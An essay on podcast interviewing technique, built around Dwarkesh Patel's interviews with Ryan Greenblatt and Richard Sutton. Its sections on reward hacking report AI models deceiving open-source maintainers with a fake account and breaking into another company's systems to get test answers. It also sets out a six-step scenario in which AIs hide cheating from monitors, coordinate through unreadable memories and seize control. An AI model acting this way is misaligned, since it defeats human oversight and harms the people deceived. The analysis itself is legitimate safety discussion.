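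Greenblatt had said something similar earlier in the episode, when he mentioned that AIs' weakness at hard-to-check tasks does less to hold back capabilities. Patel left this out of his summary. The restatement therefore revealed that Patel had missed a belief Greenblatt had already expressed, and it prompted Greenblatt to explain it much more fully. Greenblatt's return to the point also suggests that it matters to him.

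Patel didn't ask whether Greenblatt would stop worrying if AIs turned out to be just as good at the safety work, but Greenblatt volunteered part of the answer. He said the situation could get back on track if AIs became capable and aligned enough in time to make each generation safer than the last. The quality of AIs' safety work is therefore a likely crux for this route to disaster, though he thought there were others.

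Most of Patel's restatements in the episode drew less out of Greenblatt. When Patel summarised how a company might reuse discoveries that its AIs made during research, Greenblatt just said, "That's right." The summary helped listeners follow the discussion but revealed nothing more about Greenblatt's view.

A guest's agreement with a restatement is more informative when the guest would have had a reason to reject it. Patel had suggested that a crux between him and Greenblatt was how well skills from checkable work would carry over to jobs such as persuading a president or running Google. Later he compared Greenblatt's position to arriving in the 18th century with steamships and machine guns, where you wouldn't need to be very good at parliamentary politics. Greenblatt said that was basically right. In his view, AIs that were good enough at research, including on robots and other hardware,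 could transform the world even if they were poor politicians. His answer showed that his belief that AI could transform the world didn't depend on Patel's proposed crux.

Restatement might also work by making guests comfortable. One participant in the steelmanning debate wrote that uncomfortable people don't reveal their true beliefs, even to themselves. That may be true, but a guest who feels understood may like the host more without telling him anything new. Asking guests how well the host listened would only measure this goodwill, so a fair test of restatement would have to count the new reasons guests give afterwards, much as the Scharff experiment in Kiel counted new pieces of information.

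At the end of the episode, Patel went through something close to the last three of Rapoport's steps. He listed what he accepted, said where he had moved towards Greenblatt's view, and added that he still wasn't convinced an AI takeover was very likely. Greenblatt said "Cool" and went on to some more general remarks, rather than repeating his argument as Wiblin would have feared.

### What Patel missed in Sutton's argument

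Patel had a harder time in September 2025 with Richard Sutton, who thinks large language models are a dead end. Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that AI methods that make good use of growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He wants AIs to learn continually from the results of their own actions.

Less than three minutes into the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel proposed a crux. Language models learn by imitating human text, and he suggested that this gives them a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed. He said that a starting point has to be a first guess at the truth, and that a language model has no goal and therefore no right answer to guess at. They then argued about whether predicting the next word is a goal.

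When Sutton predicted that systems which learn from experience would overtake language models, Patel said this didn't seem to be the crux. People on the other side also expected future systems to learn mostly from experience, but thought language models would be the foundation. He asked why they shouldn't start with one. Sutton answered that you could always start with human knowledge, and there was "never any reason why that has to be bad", but in practice it had always turned out badly. People got locked into the human-knowledge approach, and researchers with more scalable methods overtook them. He added that he was speculating about why this happens.

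That large concession suggests that both men thought the route could work in principle but disagreed about whether the people who took it would give it up in time. This is partly a question about how researchers and companies behave, and the history of AI contains some evidence on it. Patel could have asked, "So it could work, but you think the people doing it won't let go?" Instead he asked what the scalable method was, and Sutton returned to goals, saying that language models start in exactly the wrong place. Sutton had now given one objection in principle and one from history, and listeners never learned which mattered more to him.

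Restatement worked better later on, and probably the best example in the interview came from the guest, Sutton. When Patel asked how many bits of information per second a person picks up at work, Sutton guessed that he was really asking how a reward could contain enough information for all the learning an AI needs to do. Sutton then explained that an AI would also learn from everything it senses, and would build a model of what its actions lead to.

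About five minutes later, Patel began to paraphrase Sutton's view of why models sometimes generalise well, and Sutton finished the sentence for him: "Humans did it." Patel then wondered whether they were using the word "generalise" differently, and they were. Patel counted solving new kinds of mathematics problems, while Sutton counted only cases with several possible solutions, where a system finds one that will also work well on new data.

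In early October, Patel (2025) said in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that he now understood Sutton's perspective much better than he had during the interview, and he offered a steelman of it. In this version of Sutton's view, language models use most of their computing power after training, when they learn nothing. Training is inefficient and depends on human data, which is hard to scale up. It teaches models what a person would say next rather than how the world responds to their actions. Models also can't learn on the job, and an architecture that allowed this would need no separate training phase and would make the current approach obsolete. Patel suggested that this last point might be the more fundamental one.

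Patel's version of Sutton's argument is good, and easier to follow than Sutton's own. But it leaves out Sutton's argument about goals and his claim that people get locked in. Patel also gave the most weight to continual learning, a subject he raised so often that he called it his "hobby horse". This is roughly what you would expect from Bensinger's criticism.

The omission affected Patel's reply. He argued that imitation can be a useful stage, since AlphaGo learned partly from human games of Go and played better than any person, even though AlphaZero later did better still without human games. But Sutton had already granted that starting with human knowledge needn't be bad. Patel also borrowed a comparison between human data and fossil fuels, which civilisation needed to reach solar panels. If anything, this helps Sutton, because fossil fuels have proved very hard to give up. In Patel's defence,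 Sutton had also said flatly that language models were the wrong place to start, so Patel hadn't invented the position he was arguing against.

A listener on the Dwarkesh Podcast page built a different steelman. Patel had told Sutton about Arctic hunters who learn to catch seals by copying their elders. Sutton accepted the story but replied that such imitation is a small addition to trial and error, because people are animals first. The listener, who disagreed with most of what Sutton said, thought Sutton must have meant that somebody has to discover a skill before anyone can imitate it, which is a sensible point but not the one he made.

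In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton repeated the point that Patel's version left out. He said that existing knowledge and learning needn't conflict, but that "in practice they have been enemies", because people who were fond of existing knowledge wanted it to win. He has now made this point to two different interviewers, which is some evidence that he relies on it.

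Sutton discussed continual learning at length in the same interview, which supports Patel's emphasis on it. But Sutton also explained why he thinks it is necessary. In his view, the world is so much more complex than any AI that training can't prepare a system for everything it will meet, so the system has to learn as it goes. Patel left this reason out of his steelman, and without it, a listener might reasonably wonder why companies couldn't just train on more data. Patel began his reflection by apologising to Sutton for any remaining misunderstandings. Sutton could probably have pointed out these omissions in a few minutes if he had been there.

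## Asking for a concrete scenario

A host who isn't sure what he has left out of a guest's argument can ask the guest to describe, event by event, how the predicted outcome would happen. To do this, a guest who says "AI might take over" has to decide which AI acts first and why, which the general claim doesn't require.

Researchers also tell such stories to make an idea believable. When Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander about *AI 2027*, Alexander said their first aim was just to have a concrete scenario. The heads of AI companies were talking about superintelligence within five years, and people thought this was crazy because the AI they knew was a chatbot. But a story that makes superintelligence easier to imagine doesn't necessarily help anyone judge how likely it is.

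Patel's interview with Ryan Greenblatt in August 2026 shows both uses. For the first 45 minutes, Patel used concrete examples to test Greenblatt's argument that AI progress could become extremely fast. Later, Greenblatt told a story about how AIs might end up in control.

### Three claims and some jobs to test them on

Greenblatt began by arguing that AI companies are trying especially hard to make AIs good at AI research, and that recursive self-improvement could start once AIs match the best human researchers. Patel split this into three claims before he would discuss it:

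- AI research is easy to check, so companies can train AIs to do it.
- Automating it would produce four or five years of progress in one year.
- The AI at the end of that year could do practically any job.

He then gave examples of what "any job" would mean. If you dropped the AI into Texas politics in the 1940s, it would outmanoeuvre Lyndon Johnson. At TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, it would learn to improve the manufacturing process. It would also be a better video editor than the people who edit Patel's show. Patel asks guests about his video editors so often that it has become a joke online. He does so because he thinks it's easy to get lost in abstractions about jobs you don't understand, and he knows why language models find video editing hard.

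Patel had offered the jobs as examples of a single ability, but Greenblatt expected AIs to master them at different times. He expected AIs to be able to replace the video editors at around the time they fully automated AI research, depending on how much effort companies put into video, and to master Texas politics later. A guest asked only when AI would reach "human level" might have had either job in mind.

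These scenarios aren't equally good tests, though. Patel will know when he no longer needs an editor, but nobody can test an AI in 1940s Texas, so that example mainly shows how large the claim is.

### Whether AIs can practise AI research

Greenblatt described how a company might train an AI to do research by setting it many small tasks that a computer can score, such as training a tiny model on eight chips and finding ways to reduce its errors faster. Patel turned this into a story about future models. GPT-7.5 practises on a hundred such tasks and becomes GPT-8, a superb researcher, which then helps to build GPT-9. In one of the tasks, GPT-7.5 has to build an AI that gets better at a video game as it plays, by whatever method works.

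Once Patel had a list of tasks, he could ask what was missing. He worried that it left out new ideas such as scaling laws, the formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Researchers can check whether such an idea helps only after a long investigation. He said AIs had been solving specific problems in mathematics but hadn't come up with anything like group theory.

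Greenblatt replied that AI research is a much shallower subject than mathematics, and that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. He added that AI research may even suit AIs better than mathematics does, because researchers can tell when they are halfway to their goal, and separate improvements usually add up. He worried more that AIs would lack good judgement about the details of experiments than that they would lack some deep insight.

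Patel later asked which part of AI research is the hardest to check, probably his best question in this part of the interview. Greenblatt said it was making decisions about very large experiments, because a company gets only a few tries. He suggested ways around this, such as predicting the results from smaller experiments, and expected AIs to be good enough at it anyway. But Patel had asked him for the weakest step in his own story, and got a specific place where the loop might stall.

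This part of the conversation also helps explain why Patel changed his forecast. In August, he treated the lack of new theory as an objection, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he argued that it hardly matters. Mathematicians mostly care about hard problems because solving them may deepen their understanding, whereas AI companies just want training to work better, so solving one well-defined problem after another is much more useful in AI research. By then, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize, but it could not found new fields of mathematics. Greenblatt had given Patel a similar argument three months earlier.

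### Moving five years of progress into the past

"Five years of progress in one" is hard to picture, so Patel imagined that researchers had automated AI research when GPT-3 was new and had to produce Anthropic's Mythos by the end of the year. Greenblatt estimated that Mythos took roughly a thousand times as much computing power to train as GPT-3, and no one could have built that many chips in a year. He and Patel worked out that the automated researchers would have had to discover everything people discovered in the meantime, and then find enough further improvements to do without the extra chips. The need for those further improvements is easy to miss when someone just talks about years of progress.

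Patel's historical example also led him to ask what else had changed since GPT-3. AI companies had spent billions of dollars paying human experts to write sample answers and build practice tasks in programming, law and other fields. He doubted that an AI could have made GPT-3's successors good at coding without their help.

Greenblatt thought that the experts mattered less than learning which practice tasks to build, and that AIs were already doing much of the building. Patel replied that Google was reportedly paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a company that makes these tasks, so buyers must think they are valuable. Greenblatt asked how much AI companies spend on data compared with computing power, and Patel agreed that most of the money goes to computing power. But Patel said that oil is also a small share of the economy, and the economy would stop without it.

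That is a good reply, but it undermines his own argument about Mechanize, as Greenblatt pointed out. If spending is weak evidence of what progress depends on, so is a high price for one company.

They got further later in the interview, when Patel mentioned an experiment he was already working on with a student, Jerry Han, to compare how much AI had improved because of better data and how much because of better methods. When Patel asked for a prediction, Greenblatt said they needed to be careful about the word "data", which could mean material that companies pay experts to write or internet text that researchers have become better at selecting. He thought nearly all the improvement in pre-training data (the text a model first learns to predict) came from better selection.

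In November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel reported that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better model designs did. He found that the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better ways of generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without experts in other fields. Greenblatt's prediction about selection was therefore largely right, though Patel could have taken the overall result as support for his own side of the August argument.

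The experiment doesn't settle the whole dispute, because it covered publicly released pre-training data, and Patel's strongest example, coding, depends heavily on the practice tasks that models get after pre-training.

### The crux Patel named aloud

The dispute over expert data had led them back to the claim about doing any job before Patel mentioned the experiment. Patel wanted to know how GPT-8 would lead to an AI that could run a chip factory, get a bill through Congress or do what Henry Kissinger and Steve Jobs did. He said the very smart people he knows aren't much use in fields they don't understand. For example, a bright new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do.

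"But how long have they had to learn?" Greenblatt asked. He imagined training an AI on a huge variety of unfamiliar tasks until it became extremely good at working out what was going on and learning from its mistakes. Such an AI wouldn't need to know how to make chips before it arrived at TSMC. As evidence, he said that when current AIs have to change a large computer program they haven't seen before, they might understand it in an hour or so about as well as a person would after a few weeks. That is still less than someone who has worked on the program for two years would understand, but older models only reached the level of a person after about a day.

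Patel then said there "seems to be a crux here", meaning the question of how well skill at checkable work carries over to persuading a president or running Google. This is question Q in almost the same words. Patel called it an empirical question and said we would have to wait and see.

Whether skills carry over does seem to be a double crux for the claim that the resulting AI could do any job, since neither of them could believe that claim if skills didn't carry over. But it isn't a double crux for the claim that the AI would be dangerous, as Greenblatt's answer about steamships and machine guns showed.

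In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reached the same crux by discussing travel booking. Narayanan thought AIs could learn to handle unusual cases, but would often have to learn on the job in real organisations, which limits how fast they can improve. Cotra asked what would happen if AIs got better at transferring skills from areas where data is easy to collect. Predictions about travel booking are also much easier to check than predictions about running Google.

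Patel found another problem by returning to his story about GPT-8. When people build a disappointing model today, they notice because they try to use it. GPT-8 would need to find out whether GPT-9 could run a business, but it couldn't use a company's computers to simulate several years of running one. So it might keep improving GPT-9 at everything it could measure without noticing that the skills weren't carrying over.

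Greenblatt suggested holding back some tasks as a test, much as Filan suggested to David Rein, and trying the AI on odd jobs in the real world for a few days. If it did well, he said, you might think it would also do well over longer periods. He might be right, but whether skill at three-day tasks carries over to three-year ones was part of what he and Patel were trying to work out, so Patel had found a step that Greenblatt could only support by assuming part of his conclusion.

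### Whether the examples led Patel astray

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who doubted OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, thought Patel had asked the wrong sub-question. As Mowshowitz understands him, Patel believes that an AI learns a task only from checkable examples of that task, although it can combine what it has learned in modestly new ways. Anyone who believed this would naturally list jobs and ask where the data for each will come from. Mowshowitz doesn't think even current AIs work like that, let alone smarter ones, so he thinks it matters little which jobs companies have data for.

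Mowshowitz has a point about how Patel used to describe AI training, but he overstates Patel's view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) wrote that companies were trying to train skills into their models, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He took this as a sign of how limited the models were, and argued that the whole approach would be "doomed" if companies were close to an AI that learned the way people do. He was describing the AIs of 2025, not every possible AI, and in the interview he said it was an open question how far skills carry over.

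Asking for a concrete scenario can still draw the guest into details that the argument doesn't depend on. If a host asks how an AI would learn to negotiate with Iran, the most direct answer is about negotiation data. Greenblatt had to set the example aside to say that a good enough learner wouldn't need such data. A less confident guest might have spent ten minutes discussing transcripts of peace talks, and the host would have concluded that the argument depended on them.

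By November, Patel was reasoning more as Mowshowitz wanted. He now argued that better learning methods tend to help everywhere, pointing out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. But he still used the video editor as an example, saying that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "it can't be my video editor". The job is still a good check on what current AIs can do, even if it was a poor way to investigate how future ones would learn.

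### From cheating to takeover

A little over an hour into the interview, Patel asked Greenblatt what could go wrong. They discussed reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in a way its trainers didn't intend, and went through some recent incidents. In one, as Greenblatt understood it, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Mythos, and the model tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. When the owner refused the code, Mythos created a second account to pose as another user and vouch for it.

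Patel found this frightening because he had thought that training strengthens the particular tricks that earn a reward, and doesn't make an AI want the reward itself. On that view, an AI that got a high score by escaping from its test environment would be more likely to escape again, but it wouldn't start deceiving strangers. It certainly wouldn't take over the world, because it would never have practised that in training. An AI that cared about succeeding by any means might do so even without the practice.

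Greenblatt said models learn both specific habits and more general tendencies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, would write the expected answers to tests directly into its code, which was probably a specific habit. Researchers have also shown that some models have a general tendency to pursue whatever a grader would score highly, and he thought newer models were generalising further. Patel's old belief is a good candidate for a crux, because it explained why he hadn't worried about reward hacking, and he volunteered it when an incident didn't fit it.

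Patel then asked what came next in the story, and Greenblatt offered to tell a scenario. He told it over the next hour, with many interruptions, roughly like this:

1. AIs cheat on hard tasks in more elaborate ways as they become more capable.
2. AI companies catch some of the cheating and train the AIs not to do it.
3. The cheating that nobody catches still earns rewards, so the AIs learn to hide it better and for longer.
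4. AIs do more of the companies' work and invent technologies that people can't understand, so even AI monitors miss a lot.
5. AIs work in large teams with shared goals, and whole teams sometimes cheat together.
6. Seizing control becomes a reliable way to get a high score. Some AIs start, and others join in.

Patel had doubts about the third step, and asked more than once why punishment wouldn't simply teach the AIs to be honest. (The section on unanswered questions covers Greenblatt's response.) But he accepted that cheating might become very destructive. He said he would "get off the train" at the sixth step. He could picture an AI that ran a company and inflated its profits until the business collapsed six months later, as Enron did after its accounting fraud. If this happened everywhere, it would be like flash crashes throughout the economy, which would be terrible but wouldn't be a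 takeover.

The main advantage of asking for steps is that interviewers can say which one they doubt. If Patel had heard only Greenblatt's conclusion, he could have said little more than that it sounded unlikely. Because he had heard the steps, he could say that he accepted massive fraud by AIs but didn't see how it led to a takeover.

### Why Patel got off the train

Patel raised his reasons for stopping there one at a time, starting with motive. An AI that wants a high score for designing a new iPhone could break into OpenAI's computers, give itself the score and stop, so he asked why it would go on to take over the world. He was thinking of a recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to get the answers to a test. Greenblatt couldn't comment on the incident because he was helping to lead the investigation.

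He answered the general question, though. If AIs kept breaking into OpenAI, the company would make its systems more secure and train the AIs not to attack them. This training might select for AIs that plan further ahead, or that want something harder to fake than a number on a server. And if taking over became easy, an AI might do it just to keep its options open.

Patel also thought people would react long before then. He expected that if an AI killed a thousand people to improve its company's quarterly profits, everyone would insist on solving the problem before building anything more powerful. Greenblatt agreed that this might happen, and that quite ordinary fixes might be enough. But he said people could still handle a manageable situation terribly. He could imagine the United States and China deciding they couldn't risk slowing down, or companies training away the visible incidents without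 fixing the cause.

Then Patel asked why billions of AIs from different companies would take part. He could see how training would make an AI loyal to its own team, but not why it would join a "global communist uprising". Greenblatt replied that related models can share traits nobody chose. Google DeepMind had found that its models seemed depressed and kept calling themselves failures. Some of the data used to prepare each new model caused this, even after researchers removed every example that sounded depressed. Greenblatt also expected AIs to share memories in a form people couldn't read, which would let them plan together in private.

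The story about the depressed models is weak evidence for the step Patel doubted, which is that AIs from rival companies would recognise a common interest and act on it at the same moment. It shows only that one company's AIs can inherit an odd trait from their predecessors.

Greenblatt gave a better answer late in the conversation. The AIs that develop a company's next model could secretly give it their own values, and these could persist through later models until AIs were running much of the world. This would require far fewer AIs to cooperate at the start. He mentioned it just after Patel asked him for an overall probability, and Patel then summed up his own position without discussing it.

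Patel ended the interview still doubting that a takeover was very likely. We know which step he rejected, but not which of his three objections he was still relying on. Greenblatt's late addition should have worried him if he thought that AIs wouldn't coordinate, but it needn't have changed his view much if he was counting on people to react to smaller disasters. He could have found out which objection mattered to him by asking himself whether he would accept the sixth step if one company's AIs could manage it alone.

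The scenario was even less useful for finding Greenblatt's crux. In the 80,000 Hours interview, eighteen months before his interview with Patel, the route to takeover he found most plausible was that seemingly well-behaved AIs would secretly sabotage safety research. In August 2026, he told Patel that reward hacking was only one possible route, and that a takeover would probably happen for some quirky reason they hadn't discussed.

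His conclusion is therefore hard to refute by attacking a single scenario. Suppose a researcher sees five unrelated routes to a takeover, each with an 8% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. If a host completely refutes one of them, the chance falls only to about 28%, so the researcher could reasonably remain almost as worried as before.

A host can still use several stories by asking what they have in common. Greenblatt volunteered an answer near the end of his interview with Patel, when he said that much of his concern was just that it's "pretty spooky" to have an enormous number of very smart AIs running the world when people don't really understand what is going on. That concern applies to both the friendly AIs he described to Wiblin and the cheating ones he described to Patel. It resembles what Eli Tyre calls a generating belief, and it's a much better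 candidate for Greenblatt's crux than any of the six steps. Patel agreed that it was spooky, but he didn't ask how worried Greenblatt would be if people did understand what the AIs were doing.

### What explaining does to confidence

Asking for a mechanism should also help because people often think they understand things better than they do. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a zip, which most people believe they can explain until they try. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In a typical experiment, people rate their understanding of something, write a detailed explanation of it, and then rate their understanding again, usually lower.

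Fernbach et al. (2013) suspected that people hold extreme views on complicated policies partly because they think they know how the policies work. After trying to explain in detail how a policy would produce its effects, people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for supporting or opposing the policy didn't have these effects. In another experiment, people who had explained the mechanism gave less money to campaign groups on the issue.

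If this effect were reliable, it would be useful to interviewers. Asking "How would that happen?" would make guests notice the gaps in their explanations and reconsider, whereas asking "Why do you believe that?" would let them recite their reasons.

But it hasn't held up well. FORRT's page *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two attempts to repeat the study and records both as failures. In the earlier one, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered experiments with just over a thousand people in total. People reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions didn't become significantly more moderate. According to FORRT's *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Walker and colleagues (2023) found that people took more extreme positions when they had to explain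 how they understood a policy.

There is good evidence that explaining how something works makes people less sure they understand it, but it doesn't reliably change their conclusions. This may be because their conclusions never depended on the mechanism. Someone who supports a carbon tax because their friends do, or because they think polluters should pay, can discover that they don't know how the tax works and still support it. That would be useful for an interviewer to know, because it means the mechanism wasn't a crux.

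Meyers and colleagues found that trying to explain one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. So a guest who has just struggled through a takeover scenario might become less confident about everything for a while, not just the scenario. If they then admit to being unsure about some step, the host should ask what in particular they don't know.

The participants in these experiments were mostly explaining things they had never studied closely, while Greenblatt thinks about AI takeover for a living and has told several versions of the story before. But he behaved rather like the people in the replications. He said "it's kind of unclear" at step after step, and acknowledged that he might have much of it wrong because the arguments are so complicated. He still gave what Patel called a pretty high chance of takeover. His uncertainty about the steps was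 consistent with that estimate, because he didn't think the danger depended on that particular path.

### Why detail makes a story convincing

Hearing a scenario may make the audience overestimate how likely it is, even though telling it may make the guest less sure of the details. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. A suspension could happen with or without an invasion, so the two events together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Yet the second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

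Tversky and Kahneman called this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable, but a good detail makes it easier to believe. Suppose each of the six steps from cheating to takeover has an 80% chance of following from the ones before. The whole path then has a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 26%, which is probably lower than most people would guess after agreeing with every step. If Greenblatt added a seventh step with a 90% chance, the probability would drop to about 24%.

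His answer to Patel about coordination is a good example. A takeover in which AIs coordinate through shared memories that people can't read is less likely than one in which they coordinate by any means. But the memories make the story more coherent, because they would explain how the AIs made their plans.

It can still be reasonable to become more worried after hearing a detail. If Patel had believed that AIs had no way to coordinate, learning of one should have raised his estimate of the chance of takeover. The error is to consider the detailed story more likely than the general outcome it belongs to, or to raise the estimate only because the events are now easy to picture. A transcript rarely shows whether someone had a good reason to become more worried or made one of these errors. Patel said at the end that he had become more inclined to think reward hacking could last longer and grow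 more dangerous. This was probably partly because he had learned about a mechanism he had overlooked and partly because he had spent two hours with a vivid story.

The same problem affects reassuring stories. Greenblatt also told one in which AI companies get their act together and honest, careful AIs take over safety research before it's too late. He said he could "totally imagine that". He could also imagine the takeover in detail, so his ability to tell a story is a poor measure of how likely he thinks it is.

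Hosts should probably ask more often for a scenario in which things go well, especially from guests who expect one. Patel's belief that people would stop AI development after an AI killed a thousand people is also a scenario, but a much shorter one. He didn't say who would order the AI companies to stop, whether Chinese companies would stop too, or how anyone would know when it was safe to continue. Greenblatt questioned some of this, but nobody asked Patel to go through it step by step, which might have helped him notice the step he was missing.

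## Asking for numbers

Greenblatt could picture both a takeover and a happy ending, so Patel couldn't tell from his stories alone how worried he was. Near the end of their August 2026 interview, Patel asked him for the probability, across all scenarios and not just the one they had discussed, of something "we would categorize as takeover by 2040", assuming people were still around to recognise it. Greenblatt said maybe 35 or 40%.

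A number is useful mainly because it shows how large a disagreement is. Patel finished by saying he still wasn't convinced that a takeover was "super likely". He gave no figure, and someone who put the chance at 35% could honestly say the same. After two hours of argument, listeners can't tell whether Patel meant 30%, which would nearly match that person's estimate of the overall risk, or 3%, which would be less than a tenth of it.

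Listeners can also check a number later. In a February 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt told Wiblin that AIs could do software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. He expected them to manage tasks of 8 or 16 hours in a little less than two years. When Wiblin asked how fast this length was doubling, Greenblatt guessed that it would double every two to four months over the next year.

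Those two forecasts are inconsistent. Going from 1.5 hours to 8–16 hours takes roughly two and a half to three and a half doublings, so the first forecast implies a doubling every six to nine months. The second implies that AIs would reach somewhere between 12 and 96 hours within a year. In February 2026 Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, said METR's measurements had reached about 14 hours, though he warned against taking the figure literally because AIs were starting to become too capable for the test. The low end of the faster forecast was therefore about right, and the slower forecast was too cautious. Nobody could have checked this if Greenblatt had only said that progress would be very rapid.

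A single figure can hide disagreement because people can reach it in very different ways. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of a takeover by 2040 at 36%, and both think it could happen only after companies automate AI research. One thinks companies are 90% likely to do that by 2040, and that a takeover would follow 40% of the time. The other thinks automation is only 45% likely but would lead to a takeover 80% of the time.

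Unclear definitions also make estimates hard to interpret. Patel worded his question fairly carefully, giving a date and including every route to takeover. But in the route Greenblatt had once called the most plausible, AIs quietly gain control while everyone thinks things are going well, and they might keep people deceived indefinitely. It isn't clear whether Greenblatt's 35 or 40% includes a takeover that nobody has noticed by 2040.

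### The same researcher, eighteen months apart

The hosts of Greenblatt's two long interviews asked him for different things, which makes it harder to see how his forecasts changed as AI improved.

| | Wiblin, February 2025 | Patel, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the host asked | The chance of being able to "largely automate AI R&D", or roughly automate a whole AI company, within about four years | Whether Greenblatt was expecting automated AI research "by 2030 or something" |
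| What would count | The capability exists, even if no company fully uses it | Full automation of AI research |
| Greenblatt's answer | About 25% within four years and 50% within eight | Around 2030 or 2031 |
| Progress in the following year | Five or six orders of magnitude in algorithms | Four or five years of AI progress |

Eight years from February 2025 is early 2033, so the date by which Greenblatt thought automation was as likely as not seems to have moved about two years closer. But "largely" automating research is easier than fully automating it, which suggests his view moved further than that. Automating a whole company, including its business decisions, is harder than automating its research, which suggests his view moved less.

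Patel also put a date in his question, and Greenblatt's answer was close to it. Greenblatt forecasts for a living, so he probably didn't just adopt Patel's guess. Still, Wiblin's question was safer, because he named a period and let Greenblatt supply the probability. Wiblin also asked for the number first and then said that many people would wonder whether it was "pure speculation", so Greenblatt had to spend the next few minutes giving his evidence. Patel asked for the takeover figure last, when there was hardly any time left to discuss it.

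The two forecasts in the bottom row of the table can be compared by expressing both as multiples. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so five or six of them would mean that researchers could train an equally capable model with 100,000 to a million times less computing power. Greenblatt told Patel that five years of AI progress in one year would take about eight years' worth of progress in algorithms, because nobody could build new chips fast enough to help much. At the earlier interview's rate of three- to fivefold a year for algorithms, eight years gives an improvement of between 3⁸, or about 6,600 times, and 5⁸, or about 390,000 times.

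The two ranges overlap, so Greenblatt may have lowered this forecast a little or not changed it at all. He had also told Wiblin there was about a one in four chance that automation would leave progress barely faster than before, or slower still. Anyone who remembers only "five years in one" will think he was much surer than he was.

### Two medians and a delay

Greenblatt also told Patel that he expected AIs to beat people at every job by around 2033, about two years after his date for the automation of AI research. But he said that if he saw AIs fully automating the research, he would expect them to beat people at every job within about a year. He noticed that this sounded odd and explained that "the difference between medians is bigger than the median difference between milestones". Then he said "Anyway, whatever", and Patel started talking about his video editors.

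Greenblatt was right. His median date for an event is the date by which he thinks it is 50% likely to have happened. The table shows five invented futures, each equally likely.

| Future | AIs automate AI research | AIs beat people at every job | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| 2 | 2029 | 2030 | 1 year |
| 3 | 2031 | 2037 | 6 years |
| 4 | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| 5 | 2036 | 2037 | 1 year |
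| Median | 2031 | 2033 | 1 year |

The delay is one year in four of the five futures. In the third, progress stalls after companies automate the research, perhaps because they run short of computing power. That pushes the second milestone from 2032 to 2037 and moves the median date for that milestone to 2033. The two median dates now come from different futures (the third and the fourth), so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the delay in any of them.

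The delay matters because it is the time available to check whether the new systems are safe. A listener who subtracts 2031 from 2033 will think people would probably have two years, but Greenblatt thinks they would probably have one year or less. A host can avoid this misunderstanding by asking for the delay directly: "If it happens in 2031, how long until the next step?"

Later in the episode, Greenblatt said that on his "default modal timeline", the situation would become really alarming in about three years, in 2029. The mode is the most likely date, and it usually comes before the median when a forecaster thinks there is some chance of a very long wait. Patel's title for the episode mentions 2032. Most of the differences between 2029, 2031, 2032 and 2033 come from what each date measures, though someone could mistake them for indecision on Greenblatt's part.

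### An argument about the word "data"

Asking for a number can help even when the guest doesn't give one. Patel and Greenblatt had been arguing for about a quarter of an hour over whether AI progress depends on data from human experts when Patel described the experiment he was running with Jerry Han. They would train models on the best data available in 2026, using the best training recipe from each year since 2019. Then they would keep the latest recipe and vary the year of the data. Patel asked whether Greenblatt wanted to "pre-register" a forecast, meaning to state it before the results came in, of how large a "compute multiplier" came from each. (If a new recipe gets the same performance from a fifth of the computing power, its multiplier is five.)

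Greenblatt objected to the word "data" instead of giving a figure. He had been arguing about the money companies spend on experts, whereas Patel's experiment would measure every improvement in the text. He gave the example of two public collections of web pages, OpenWebText and the newer FineWeb. FineWeb is better because researchers learned how to choose and filter pages, and they can study that with some chips and no experts. He preferred to call this an algorithmic improvement. Patel first said that experts were "partially" responsible for better data, but then accepted that this kind of work was more like automated research.

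A hypothetical example shows how much the answer depended on whether filtering counted as data or research. If better data gave a multiplier of 12 and better recipes gave 4, Patel could say that data mattered most. But if the 12 came from a tenfold gain from filtering and a 1.2-fold gain from experts' writing, Greenblatt could count the filtering as research. Research would then have a multiplier of 4 × 10 = 40, and experts' writing would have 1.2. Both could accept every measurement and still think the results supported their own side.

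Greenblatt then suggested an experiment closer to their disagreement, which was about the training models get after they have learned to predict text. In one version, Anthropic's Mythos would design this training with the best current methods, text from the internet and very little help from experts. In the other, it would have the methods of 2024 and a huge amount of expert help. He thought the first version would do quite well. He cautioned that Mythos might not be able to produce a model more capable than itself, so the experimenters would have to choose carefully which model to train.

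The request for a number turned a vague dispute into two experiments, one of which Patel was already running. It's a pity he didn't ask for a number again once they had agreed on the terms. "Quite well" is hard to score, because Greenblatt could have counted a wide range of results as a success.

### "What's your P(doom)?"

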